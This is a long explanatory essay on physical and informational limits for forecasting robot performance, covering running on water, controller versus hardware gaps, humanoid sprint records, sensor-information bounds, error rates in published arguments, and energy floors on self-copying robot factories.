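Larger animals run across water by hitting it with their feet. The basilisk lizard, which weighs about 90 grams, takes about eight strides a second, and the western grebe, which weighs 1.5 kilograms, runs some 20 metres this way during courtship. *Humans Running in Place on Water at Simulated Reduced Gravity* (Minetti, Ivanenko and colleagues, 2012) gives two conditions for running on water, which the biologists Glasheen and McMahon had established for the lizard. The foot must leave the water before the air-filled hole it made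 closes, and each step must push the body up enough to offset the pull of gravity over the time the step takes.

The second condition gives the speed a person would need. Gravity's pull over a step of duration *T* amounts to *mgT*. A foot of area *S*, driven down at speed *u*, meets a resistance of ½*C*ρ*Su*², where ρ is now the density of water and *C* is about 0.7, and keeps pushing for a time *h*/*u* if it travels a depth *h*. Setting the two equal gives

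*u* = 2*mgT*/(*C*ρ*Sh*)

To run on water, a 70-kilogram person with feet of 0.02 square metres, steps of 0.3 seconds and a push as deep as the leg is long, 0.9 metres, would need a foot speed of 33 metres per second. The power is weight times foot speed, *mgu*, as in hovering, or about 22,000 watts. A strong athlete can produce perhaps 1,500 watts for a few seconds. This rough calculation ignores the foot's slap at the surface and the buoyancy of the hole it makes in the water, but the result is close to Glasheen and McMahon's estimate of more than 30 metres per second and about 15 times the available muscle power.

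Minetti and colleagues looked for the conditions under which a person could run on water. They hung six people, with an average mass of 66 kilograms, in a harness over a wading pool and supported part of their weight with a steady upward pull. Each wore small stiffened fins of 0.075 square metres, which made their feet about as large relative to their legs as a lizard's. A trial counted as a success if the person ran on the spot for 7 or 8 seconds without sinking.

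| Share of Earth's gravity | People who stayed up, out of six |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6 |
| 13% | 5 |
| 16% (the Moon) | 4 |
| 19% | 3 |
| 22% | 1 |

The lizard model, with human figures put in, gave an upper limit of 22 per cent of Earth's gravity, and nobody managed to run on water above that limit. This agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Minetti and colleagues took the speed and duration of the stroke from the same experiments. The harness also reduced the weight of the runners but not of the water, which fell back into the hole in about 0.3 seconds instead of the 0.75 it would take on the Moon. The runners therefore had to step faster than they would there. But the water also gave them more buoyant support than it would on the Moon, and the team thought these errors may have partly cancelled. The runners also didn't have to move forwards. These problems don't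 change the conclusion that people can't run on water on Earth, because the rough formula gives a power requirement of about 6,000 watts even with fins, four times what an athlete can deliver.

A robot can get around the limit on running on water by using floats, which need only displace enough water to support its weight, or by moving forward fast enough. A barefoot water skier can stand on water at about 65 kilometres an hour because the boat supplies the push that the skier's legs can't.

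### Why these three bounds hold

Most of the arguments that failed in earlier sections applied to only one way of doing a task, such as a single stroke of muscle or a wing at a fixed speed. The bounds on battery range, hovering power and running on water apply to the task itself. Any legged robot needs a battery that holds enough energy to move its weight the required distance, and hovering requires pushing air down whatever the shape of the wings. To get past these bounds, a designer has to change the task by bringing in energy from outside, landing, flying forwards on a wing or wearing floats. These changes are hard to hide, so anyone who doubts a claim can ask about each one.

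The constants in these bounds are also unlikely to change much, except for the cost of transport. Gravity and the densities of air and water are fixed, and better cells might double a range but are very unlikely to multiply it by ten. RAIBO2's cost of transport was half the 0.5 used in the worked example, so the 27.5 kilometres should count as a typical range, and the bound should use a much lower cost of transport.

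The margin matters as much as the constants, and it depends on the body. A person falls short of the power needed to run on water by a factor of 15, which no training could make up. At 2,000 watts per kilogram, 11 kilograms of electric leg motors could in principle give a 70-kilogram robot the 22,000 watts it needs. The robot would still have to drive its feet down at 33 metres per second, get rid of several thousand watts of heat and carry a battery that could discharge that fast. Fitting it with fins would be more practical.

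## Separating the limits of the body from the limits of control

A robot may perform far below its body's physical limits. The standard software for Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot moves it at up to 1.6 metres per second. In 2025, researchers replaced that software and the same robot ran at 5.2 metres per second. The bounds in the previous sections allow both speeds, so a forecaster could not have predicted the increase from them. To predict it, the forecaster would need to know how much of the robot's shortfall came from its body and how much from its control software.

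### Good parts, poor runners

Animals outperform robots at running in range, agility and robustness, which is the ability to keep going when the body or the ground changes. To find the cause, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024, *Why animals can outrun robots*) divided a runner into five subsystems and compared the animal and engineered versions of each.

| Subsystem | Where animals lead | Where engineering leads |
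|---|---|---|
| Power | Fat yields over twice as much useful energy per kilogram as engine fuel and 50 times as much as batteries | Batteries deliver more power per kilogram, and a petrol tank refills about ten times as fast as a battery charges or an animal digests |
| Frame | Spongy bone is very good at stopping cracks | Carbon fibre is 3 to 5 times as stiff for its weight as bone or metal, and about 10 times as strong |
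| Actuation | Muscle gives 2 to 5 times the torque per kilogram of a motor without gears | Motors give at least 10 times the power per kilogram, and gears can close the torque gap |
| Sensing | A person has about 250,000 touch and stretch receptors, and a robot has a handful of sensors | Strain gauges detect far smaller changes |
| Control | Brains have vastly more neurons and connections than artificial networks of the same type | A network cable carries a signal with less than a thousandth of a nerve's delay |

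Burden and colleagues conclude that differences in parts explain little of the performance gap between robots and animals. They imagine a cyborg that combines the best biological and engineered parts, with fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles, fast wiring and an enormous neural network. They suspect it still could not match an animal's agility or robustness, even in a simulation where nothing breaks and the controller knows the exact state of everything.

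They attribute the gap, by elimination, to the way engineers put the parts together, and name four obstacles. Engineers have no agreed measures of agility and robustness. Improving one part can hold back another. Combined parts behave in ways that no single part does. There are far too many possible combinations to search by trial and error.

The cyborg simulation is the weak step, because Burden and colleagues did not run it and report only a suspicion about what it would show. Burden (2024), in *Why can animals outrun robots?*, concedes as an exception that fat does explain why animals go further without refuelling, though the advantage disappears if the robot can stop at a socket. He also describes a parasitic wasp that uses fewer than 400 neurons to fly, find its hosts and infect them, which is evidence that a small brain can do a great deal with the right body.

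Robotic rats show the same pattern on a small scale. Siddall (2023), in *Ethorobotic rats for rodent behavioral research*, puts the power of mammalian muscle at about 200 watts per kilogram, against about 700 for a good hobby servo motor and considerably more for the best brushless motors. A rat running as hard as it can for half an hour averages about 7 watts, which a 50-gram battery could supply for an hour. The robots in Siddall's survey used about 13 watts on average, judging by their batteries, yet most were slower than rats. None of the legged ones passed 0.3 metres per second, while rats run at about 1. NeRmo, a 275-gram robot that moved at 0.3 metres per second on about 18 watts, had a cost of transport of about 22, more than forty times the 0.5 in the previous section's worked example. Its motors had more than enough power, but its legs turned very little of it into forward movement.

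### New software on the same robot

The new software for Spot came from reinforcement learning, in which a program controls a simulated robot over many attempts and keeps the changes that earn a higher score. The finished controller, called a policy, then runs on the real robot, where it often does worse because the simulation gets some of the robot's physics wrong.

In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) first trained a policy in an ordinary simulation, and it reached 3.7 metres per second. They then recorded the Spot robot's joints as it followed scripted commands, and gave the simulated robot the same commands. An optimisation program adjusted eight numbers for joint friction and the torque the motors can give at each speed, until the simulated joints moved in the same statistical pattern as the real ones. A policy trained in the corrected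 simulation reached 5.2 metres per second on a running track, with all four feet off the ground for part of each stride. It also kept Spot upright on plexiglass covered in soapy water.

The rise from 1.6 to 5.2 exaggerates what learning added, since a company selling robots to factories has good reason to keep them well below their top speed. The rise from 3.7 to 5.2, about 40 per cent, is a fairer measure because both policies were trying to run fast. Other robots gained by similar amounts. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a learned motor model raised the speed record of the Swiss robot ANYmal by 25 per cent, and that a similar method made the Korean robot Hound 44 per cent faster. In all three cases, engineers raised the speed by giving the learning program a more accurate model of the robot's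 motors and joints.

Even 5.2 metres per second may not be Spot's limit. Miller and colleagues noticed that both policies swung the legs forward too slowly, and they attribute this to limits on Spot's power distribution that their simulation left out.

### A limit that was only a habit

Tao and colleagues compare robots by dividing weight times top speed by the motors' maximum power. This is the inverse of the cost of transport, with maximum motor power in place of measured power. Most four-legged robots score between 0.6 and 0.8, but RAIBO2, the marathon runner of the previous section, scores about 1.2, and Tao and colleagues' own robot, BP2, scores 1.475. At a ratio of 0.8, BP2's top speed would have been below 6 metres per second, but it ran at 10.74 on concrete and 13.2 on a treadmill. As with LeConte's heaviest birds, the usual range reflected what people had built so far rather than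 a limit set by the hardware.

BP2 got past this limit with a changed body as well as a new controller. Most designers make a robot's legs as light as possible, because a heavy leg is harder to swing. Tao and colleagues started from two pendulums hanging from one movable beam, where each pendulum's swing pushes on the other through the beam. A robot's legs affect one another through its trunk in the same way. In their simulation of a run at 10 metres per second, the hip needs about 250 newton-metres to reverse the thigh at the end of its backward swing, 2.5 times the motor's peak torque. The motion of the rest of the body supplies the remaining torque. An engineer who compared only the two torque figures would wrongly conclude that the speed was impossible, because the comparison assumes that the motor alone must reverse the leg.

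BP2 does have hardware limits. On the treadmill it stayed above 10 metres per second for 86 seconds, while its most heavily loaded hip motor warmed by about 1.8°C per second, or roughly 155°C over the run. A motor produces less torque as it heats up, and eventually the robot can't keep its balance. BP2 also starts slowly. It ran 100 metres in 12.2 seconds against a professional sprinter's 11.2, and lost nearly all of that second in the first five metres.

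### Robots against sprinters

Humanoid robots have improved faster still. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Semafor's *Chinese humanoid robot beats Bolt's time* (2026) reports that a 9.39-second run earlier in the same games was already more than 10 seconds faster than the previous year's best. Ibrahim and Chan's *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans* (2026) gives the high jumps in the table and a peak speed that Honor reported for its own robot in a trial. Usain Bolt's peak speed is from Ticong's *Unitree 'Superman' Robot Hits 45.6 km/h, Tops Usain Bolt's Peak Speed* (2026).

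| | Best humanoid, 2025 games | Best humanoid, 2026 | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | more than 19 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| High jump | 0.95 m | 2.88 m, from standing | 2.45 m, with a run-up |
| Peak running speed | at least 4.5 m/s | 14.5 m/s | about 12.4 m/s |

The jumps are hard to compare, because a human high jumper arches over the bar and raises the centre of mass by much less than the bar's height. If the robot's centre of mass rose by 2 metres, it exceeded the 1.4 metres that Borelli's law predicts for an animal of ordinary build.

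People are also slow for mammals of their size. Tao and colleagues cite a formula for mammals' top speeds that gives about 17 metres per second at 55 kilograms, the weight of Tiangong Ultra. Even the fastest humanoid is slower than that. The formula gives 16.6 metres per second for BP2's weight of 36 kilograms, so BP2 reached about 80 per cent of the speed of a typical mammal of its weight when it ran on the treadmill.

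It is difficult to say how much of the year's gain came from software. *Unitree robot hits 10 m/s to break world record* (CnTechPost, 2026) reports that Unitree's H1 went from 3.3 metres per second in August 2025 to 10 in April 2026. But *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) reports that an H1 won the 400 metres at the 2025 games in 88 seconds, an average of 4.5 metres per second, so 3.3 can't have been its top speed. The H1 that ran at 10 metres per second weighed about 62 kilograms, while the one in the previous section weighs 47, which suggests different hardware. NDTV adds that Unitree removed the robot's head and other parts for the test.

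Honor lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimetres, to 1.05 metres, before the 2026 games. If running speed grows as the square root of leg length, as walking speed does, the longer legs made the robot only about 5 per cent faster. The rest of its speed gain must come from better motors, cooling and control, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

Several of the sprinters, including the winner, ran into a padded barrier after the finish. Staff sprayed some of the fallen robots with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers. Stopping is well within what physics allows, since a robot moving at 12 metres per second can stop in about 15 metres with a braking force equal to half its weight. *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match* (Gil, 2026) reports that in household tasks at the same games, picking up beans with tweezers and opening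 a jar gave the robots much more trouble than running. A bean weighs less than a gram, so the robots can't have lacked the strength to pick one up. Jonathan Hurst, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told AP that the true test would be hours of autonomous work in warehouses and factories.

### Late information

Control has its own limits, which better software can't always remove. One of them is delay. A standing body tips like a pencil on its point, and a small lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(*L*/*g*) seconds, where *L* is the height of the centre of mass. For a humanoid with *L* = 0.9 metres, that is 0.3 seconds, so a delay of a tenth of a second lets the lean grow by 39 per cent. For a robot whose centre of mass is 2.5 centimetres up, the same delay lets the lean grow sevenfold. The time available to react shrinks as the square root of size, so small machines and animals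 need much faster reflexes. *Stability and manoeuvrability in animal movement* (Biewener, Bomphrey and colleagues, 2022) describes flies whose steering reflexes work on a scale of less than a millisecond.

Robots have an advantage in control because wires carry signals much faster than nerves. Commands took about 5 milliseconds to reach Spot's motors, and its policy issued new ones every 20 milliseconds.

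Delay also limits how fast a robot can move among things it has not seen before. A robot that sees a distance *d* ahead, reacts after a time *t* and brakes at a rate *a* can stop in time only if

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

The table gives the highest safe speed for a robot that can slow by 5 metres per second every second.

| Clear view ahead | No delay | Delay of 0.1 s | Delay of 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
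| 1 metre | 3.2 m/s | 2.7 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 10 metres | 10 m/s | 9.5 m/s | 7.8 m/s |

Reacting faster can double a robot's safe speed in a cluttered room, but it adds little when the robot can see far ahead. A robot that steers around obstacles can safely exceed these speeds, but researchers have shown that in an endless forest of randomly placed trees, a flier above a critical speed is certain to hit something eventually, however well it steers.

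### What the sensors can tell

Suppose a robot has to go through one of two gates, and someone has locked one of them at random. If it guesses, it gets through half the time. If it has a sensor that identifies the open gate 90 per cent of the time, it can get through at most 90 per cent of the time, however intelligent it is, because it has no other information about the gates. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) turns this idea into a bound that covers much harder tasks.

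Their bound needs a score for the task between 0 and 1 and two further numbers. The first is *q*, the best average score that a robot can get without looking. The second is *I*, the mutual information between the sensor's reading and the state of the world, which measures in bits how much a reading reduces uncertainty. No controller can then score more than the largest *p* for which

*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) ≤ *I*

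The left side measures how far a score of *p* is from the blind score *q*, so a sensor that provides little information can't raise the score far. For the two gates, *q* is 0.5 and *I* is 0.53 bits, and the formula gives a *p* of exactly 0.9. The formula applies to any software, including a neural network of any size trained in any way.

In one example, a simulated robot faces six pillars in random positions. It takes one reading from a depth sensor, which measures the distance to the nearest object along several rays, and then commits to one of ten preset paths. With five rays, no controller can avoid a collision more than 79 per cent of the time. A neural network trained to do the task with fifty rays succeeded about 86 per cent of the time. The five-ray robot therefore needs a better sensor to match that rate.

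How much a robot needs to see depends on the task. In another example, the robot starts on an unknown square in a short row that contains a goal and a pool of lava. Moving left once and then right twice takes it to the goal from every starting square, so it can succeed even with a sensor that reports nothing useful.

Like the physical bounds, this one has conditions. It requires an accurate description of the sensor's errors and a finite list of possible actions, and calculating it takes a lot of computing for tasks with many steps. It can also be too high, because it counts everything the sensor reports, useful or not. The 79 per cent figure applies to a robot that looks once. A real robot would look again as it moved, and each new reading would add information.

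### Hardware, control or information?

Whether a robot will soon be able to do something it can't do now depends on what is missing. The first check, as in the earlier sections, is whether its motors, battery and frame can supply the force, energy and power the task needs. If they can't, the hardware is the limit, and it will remain so until somebody builds a different body.

If the body is good enough, a human operator can often show whether the robot is limited by information or by control. If a person can do the task by driving the robot through its own cameras and sensors, the robot has all the information it needs and only its control falls short. If the person succeeds only when standing beside the robot and watching, the robot lacks information. An operator's failure is weaker evidence, because people react slowly and can't feel what the robot touches. For fast movements, a better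 test is a simulation that gives the controller the exact state of everything.

The three kinds of gap close at different speeds. Burden and colleagues point out that an advance made on one robot transfers readily to others, whereas a cockroach's improvements don't help a cheetah. A control gap can therefore close overnight for every copy of a machine already in use. Adding a sensor requires physical work on each robot, and new motors usually require a new robot.

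A company might say that its 36-kilogram four-legged robot will patrol a wood at 10 metres per second. BP2 weighs the same and has run faster, so the body can reach that speed. But BP2 kept it up for only 86 seconds, covering a little under a kilometre. A patrol of several kilometres would need better cooling, which is a hardware gap. The control is unproven, because Tao and colleagues' analysis covers only running in a straight line. Information is the tightest limit. If the trees cut the robot's view to 5 metres and it reacts in a tenth of a second, it can't go faster than about 6.6 metres per second and still stop for a fallen trunk. A detailed map or a drone overhead would give it a longer view, so the company should say whether its robot has either.

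## Stating the bound with the chance that the argument is wrong

Once a forecaster knows that a limit comes from a robot's body and not its software, the next step is to state it so that others can check it. A bare figure such as "27.5 kilometres" doesn't show which robots the limit covers or how long it is likely to last. A useful statement gives the quantity, the class of designs covered, the constants, the margin between the claim and the limit, and the workarounds already checked. Each constant needs two values, today's best and the theoretical maximum.

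Here is the statement for the claim that a legged robot will walk 1,000 kilometres on one charge.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Distance on level ground on one charge |
| Designs covered | Legged robots that carry all their energy in battery cells, with cells making up half their mass |
| Constants, today's best | Cells of 250 watt-hours per kilogram in products and 500 in demonstrations; cost of transport 0.25 |
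| Constants, theoretical | About 2,600 watt-hours per kilogram for lithium–sulphur chemistry; cost of transport 0.02 in the simplest model of walking |
| Margin | The claim is 5.4 times the limit with today's products, 2.7 times with the demonstrated cells, and far below the theoretical limit |
| Ways round checked | Charging or swapping batteries, fuel, wheels, a cable, solar panels |

The limit is 184 kilometres with today's products and about 24,000 with the theoretical constants, though no real robot will get near the second figure, because cells need casings and legs waste energy. So the statement supports "not soon" but not "never". The last row matters too, because a robot fitted with a solar panel could cover the distance in a few sunny weeks. Half a square metre of panel gives about 100 watts in full sun, and a 45-kilogram robot with a cost of transport of 0.25 needs about 130 watts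 to walk at 1.2 metres per second.

### A one-in-a-billion result

The statement still lacks the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this chance can matter more than the result. When a report gives the probability of an event, it really gives the probability of the event if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

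P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a security report concludes that the chance of a small robot jumping a 60-metre wall within ten years is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of such a jump is 10 per cent. Then

P(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The answer is one in a thousand, a million times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the report's figure to one in a trillion would change almost nothing. Cutting the chance of a flaw to 0.1 per cent would lower the answer to one in ten thousand.

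Most physical bounds are claims that something is impossible, so the first term is zero and only the second remains. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* points out that someone who is 99 per cent confident in an argument can use it to lower a probability by a factor of a hundred at most. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, spoke of a chance of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure can only be the chance of disaster if his argument is right, since no human argument is that reliable.

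### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, each of which can fail. A calculation failed in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars probe because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A model failed in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because the designers had left out the contribution of lithium-7. A theory failed when Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, since nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

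When famous limits on machines turned out to be wrong, the error was usually in the model, while Newton's laws and the conservation of energy held. Newcomb's model left out speed, and Bickerton's assumed that the explosive had to lift all of its own mass. Someone checking a bound should therefore spend most of the time on what the model assumes about the design.

This also limits what computer-checked proof can do. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) translated a widely cited 2006 physics paper into Lean, a language whose software checks every logical step, and found that the paper's main theorem was false. Tooby-Smith had chosen the paper because it seemed likely to be correct. The error affects only borderline cases, so it should do little damage to later work. Such software can catch logical errors, but it can't check whether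 the equations describe the real object, so it would have passed Newcomb's arithmetic. According to *AxQM* (2026), no proof assistant can check this even in principle.

A longer argument has more steps that could be wrong. One safety analysis for an American particle collider used about 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step gives the whole argument a 0.3 per cent chance of error, over a million times the stated risk. By contrast, the range of a battery robot comes from a single division, which a reader can check in a minute.

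### How often published arguments fail

Ord and colleagues began with the rate at which journals retract, or formally withdraw, papers. The raw rate in biomedicine was about 6 in 100,000, and one statistical model gave an estimate of 0.1 to 1 per cent if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. The rate has risen since. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reports that journals had retracted 0.12 per cent of papers published in 2021, and that the rate doubles about every 5.6 years. Ord and colleagues cited a study in which 62 per cent of retractions came from honest error, but Venturini and colleagues cite work that attributes most biomedical retractions to misconduct. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how often careful people make mistakes.

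Direct checks of papers find far more errors. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport found that 28 of 84 reviews by one algebraist reported serious errors, including 11 where the stated result was false. Bernstein (2025) warns in *The error rate of algorithm analyses* that one reviewer in one field is weak evidence, but finds the evidence for low error rates equally weak. In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) used an automated check on more than 65,000 mathematics papers and found errors in 3.6 to 13.6 per cent, depending on the field. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used an AI checker that flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 24 to 36 per cent of 2,500 machine-learning papers, depending on the venue. Human reviewers checked 316 of its flags, of all kinds, and confirmed 263.

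The essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects many cases and finds that mathematicians' results are usually true even when their proofs are flawed. In Lamport's count, 11 of the 28 seriously flawed papers, about 40 per cent, had false results. Those 11 were 13 per cent of all the papers he counted, so a 1 per cent chance of error is optimistic for a derivation that only its author has checked.

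For a forecast about machines, the chance of failure has to include a kind of failure that these counts miss. If the event is "some robot does this", the argument fails whenever a design outside the stated class succeeds, even if the derivation contains no mistake. Borelli's law, for example, was right about single strokes of muscle, but a machine that used a motor to wind a spring jumped far higher than the law's limit.

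### Replies to the formula

One objection is that a flaw in the argument could just as easily make the true probability lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that when an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. This reply doesn't hold in every case. If a billion people each hold one lottery ticket, we may misunderstand how the lottery works but still have no reason to think it favours any particular ticket, so each ticket's odds stay at one in a billion.

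Ord and colleagues also respond to the objection that no argument could reassure anyone because some chance of error always remains. They reply that independent arguments reduce that chance. The collider's safety analysis gave three reasons not to fear black holes. First, several theories imply that black holes would evaporate at once. Second, any that did not should keep their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. Third, even if both of those arguments failed, the survival of old, dense stars would rule out fast-growing black holes.

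The arguments have to be independent. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) shows that even a small chance of a shared fault makes very high confidence hard to reach, however much evidence agrees. Ten textbooks that copy one derivation count as one argument. The case against people running on water is better supported because it has both a calculation of the power needed and an experiment with runners in a harness.

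Reflective Altruism's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to a related habit in debates about the far future, where people assign an unlikely claim a "nontrivial" probability instead of offering evidence for it. The objection also applies to P(*X* if not *A*). If the argument for a bound is wrong, the claim is only as likely as it was before anyone derived the bound, which may still be very unlikely. The 10 per cent in the wall example therefore needs its own evidence, such as the record of past jumping robots.

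### Clarke's collection and the selection problem

Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints a chapter of Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* that collects failed claims of impossibility. Clarke called such a claim a "failure of nerve" when the person making it had all the relevant facts but couldn't see what they implied.

Several of the calculations in the collection were correct, but William Pickering and Lord Cherwell treated the requirements they had calculated as limits. Pickering, an astronomer, worked out that if an aeroplane needed 30 horsepower to fly at 40 miles per hour, it would need 470 to fly at 100, and concluded that aeroplanes had no hope of outracing locomotives. He lived to see them fly at 400 miles per hour. In 1945 Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, correctly calculated that a very long-range rocket would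 have to be more than 90 per cent fuel, and let his listeners conclude that it was impractical. An atomic bomb then weighed five tons, and carrying it required a rocket of about 200 tons, which Soviet engineers built.

Clarke concluded from his cases that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, a rule that Stars, Genes and Quarks (2013) quotes. His cases can't support that rule because he chose them for being failures, and people who correctly call something impossible rarely get into anthologies. The French Academy of Sciences was right, for example, when it stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines in 1775. Estimating how often such claims fail would require a list of them compiled before anyone knew the outcomes.

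The same problem affects lists of mistakes in mathematics. Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists examples up to October 2026, when a company published counterexamples to more than 30 claims about finite simple groups. The list shows that errors still happen, but Lamport's count is better evidence of how often, because it started from every review one person had written.

Selection also favours bold predictions. The Space Review's *The perils of spaceflight prediction* observes that people hail someone as a seer when a surprising prediction comes true. Clarke's record was mixed. The Harvard Crimson's *The Shape of the Future*, a review of his book, reports that he looked fifty years ahead and predicted immortality and meetings with extraterrestrials.

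### Choosing a margin

The sizes of past breaks give some idea of how far a claim should exceed a limit before a forecaster dismisses it.

| Earlier limit | Later result | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Best jump by an animal, 2.25 metres | Hawkes and colleagues' jumper, 32.9 metres | 15 |
| Load on animals' sticky pads | Climber on Stanford's pads | 25 |
| LeConte's 50-pound flying machine | Airbus A380, about 575 tonnes | 25,000 |
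| Lardner's 2,400 miles on a full load of coal | *Great Western* | 2 |
| Campbell's million tons per pound returned from the Moon | Apollo 11 | over 3 million |

The two enormous factors come from formulas that magnify errors in their inputs. LeConte's factor falls to about 5 when measured in the engine's specific power, and Campbell's falls to about 3 when measured in the exponent. Margins are therefore easier to compare when they are stated for the inputs, where these bounds were broken by factors of 2 to 25.

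The factor also depends on the baseline. The jumper's factor falls from 15 to about 3 when the baseline is the best earlier robot. These are also the famous breaks, so a typical break probably has a smaller factor.

A limit that rests on a design assumption, such as a single muscle stroke, needs a safety factor of about 25 to allow for a change of mechanism as large as those in the table. A limit that rests on today's constants needs a safety factor as large as the improvement engineers could make by the forecast date. A limit from a conservation law with fixed constants needs a much smaller one. For example, a factor of 1.4 on the ideal power to hover covers the saving from a duct.

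The bound should also allow for errors in measured constants. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. A normal distribution predicts disagreements of five standard deviations or more about once in two million comparisons, but they occurred up to 100,000 times more often. A constant from one laboratory may be much further off than its stated uncertainty suggests.

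### Cutting off a forecast or moving it

Suppose the second column of the table below gives a forecaster's probabilities for the longest distance that a legged robot will have walked on one charge by 2030. The forecaster then learns of the 367-kilometre limit, which assumes the demonstrated cells and a cost of transport of 0.25. If the limit were certain (a hard bound), the forecaster would remove the 15 per cent probability above it and scale up the other probabilities in proportion so that they total 100 per cent. If the limit has some chance of being wrong (a soft bound), the new forecast is a weighted average of this cut-off forecast and the original one.

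| Longest distance by 2030 | Before the limit | Limit with a 1% chance of failing | Limit with a 30% chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 km | 50% | 59% | 56% |
| 100 to 367 km | 35% | 41% | 39% |
| Over 367 km | 15% | 0.15% | 4.5% |

The last column fits this limit better, because engineers are still lowering the cost of transport. The 24,000-kilometre limit from the theoretical constants is much firmer, but it would not change the forecast, since nobody expects a robot to walk that far. Limits tight enough to affect a forecast often depend on constants that can improve.

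Growing the remaining figures in proportion is only one way to reassign the lost 15 per cent. If many teams are pushing towards the limit, more of it belongs just below the limit. A soft limit also needs a date. The chance that better cells and legs will beat 367 kilometres might be 30 per cent by 2030 and well over half by 2045, so a forecaster who reuses the limit for a later year has to estimate that chance again.

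## Bounding forecasts of growth: robot factories and self-copying machines

Forecasters who expect robots to transform industry quickly usually argue that robots will build more robots. This claim can be expressed as a doubling time, the time a stock of machines takes to build an equal number of new ones. Small differences in doubling time compound, so over ten years a stock that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years grows 32-fold.

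The claim must also specify what doubles and which inputs may come from outside the system. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that makers of humanoid robots doubled their yearly output every six months between 2022 and 2025. But people built those robots, with power and parts from the rest of the economy. American fighter production also drew on the wider economy during the Second World War, rising 2.8-fold a year, or doubling about every eight months, while the country converted car plants to war work. A limit on self-copying applies only to a system that makes its own parts and power, or to one so large that the rest of the economy can no longer supply it.

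### The energy floor

Suppose a kilogram of machinery takes ε joules to make, and each kilogram comes with a power supply of *p* watts. It then needs at least

τ = ε/*p*

seconds to gather the energy for one copy of itself. Engineers call this the energy payback time. If the system puts all its energy into copies, and each copy starts work as soon as it is finished, the stock grows at a rate of 1/τ and doubles in τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ. The doubling time is shorter than τ because early copies help to make later ones.

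A solar-powered robot factory shows how this works. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026), by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, puts the energy needed to produce a kilogram of steel at about 13 million joules, copper at 37 million and aluminium at 76 million. Finished machinery with motors and chips takes more, so 100 million is a reasonable round figure. If the factory has 10 watts of solar power for each kilogram of machinery, it takes 116 days to collect the energy needed to make that machinery.

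The factory also has to copy its solar panels. Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. Copying both the machinery and the panels therefore takes 116 + 365 = 481 days of output, which gives a doubling time of 333 days, or 11 months. Binder also estimated the time solar power takes to return its energy from US industrial accounts, which include more of the supply chain, and got 1.6 years. That lengthens the factory's doubling time to about 16 months.

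The 10 watts per kilogram is a plausible assumption. By Binder's figures, the aluminium industry takes 38 days to use as much energy as went into its equipment, and the semiconductor industry takes 235. The result also doesn't depend much on the energy needed to make the machinery. If that were 200 million joules per kilogram, the 11 months would become less than 14, because most of the energy goes into the panels.

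A factory can avoid this floor by drawing power from the existing grid. Making ten million 60-kilogram humanoids a year would take an average of 1.9 gigawatts, about the output of two large power stations. Making a billion a year would take only about 1 per cent of the power the world uses. The energy floor therefore does little to limit the first few million robots, and starts to matter when machines and their power supply make up a large part of the economy.

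### Panels as thin as plastic film

The time a solar panel takes to generate the energy used to make it depends mainly on how much material covers each square metre. Today's panels weigh roughly 11 kilograms per square metre because they have to survive decades outdoors. Binder designed a plastic film that weighs a tenth of a kilogram per square metre and lasts one year. Each square metre would take 4.1 million joules to make and deliver an average of 40 watts at a sunny site, so it would generate that energy in 28 hours.

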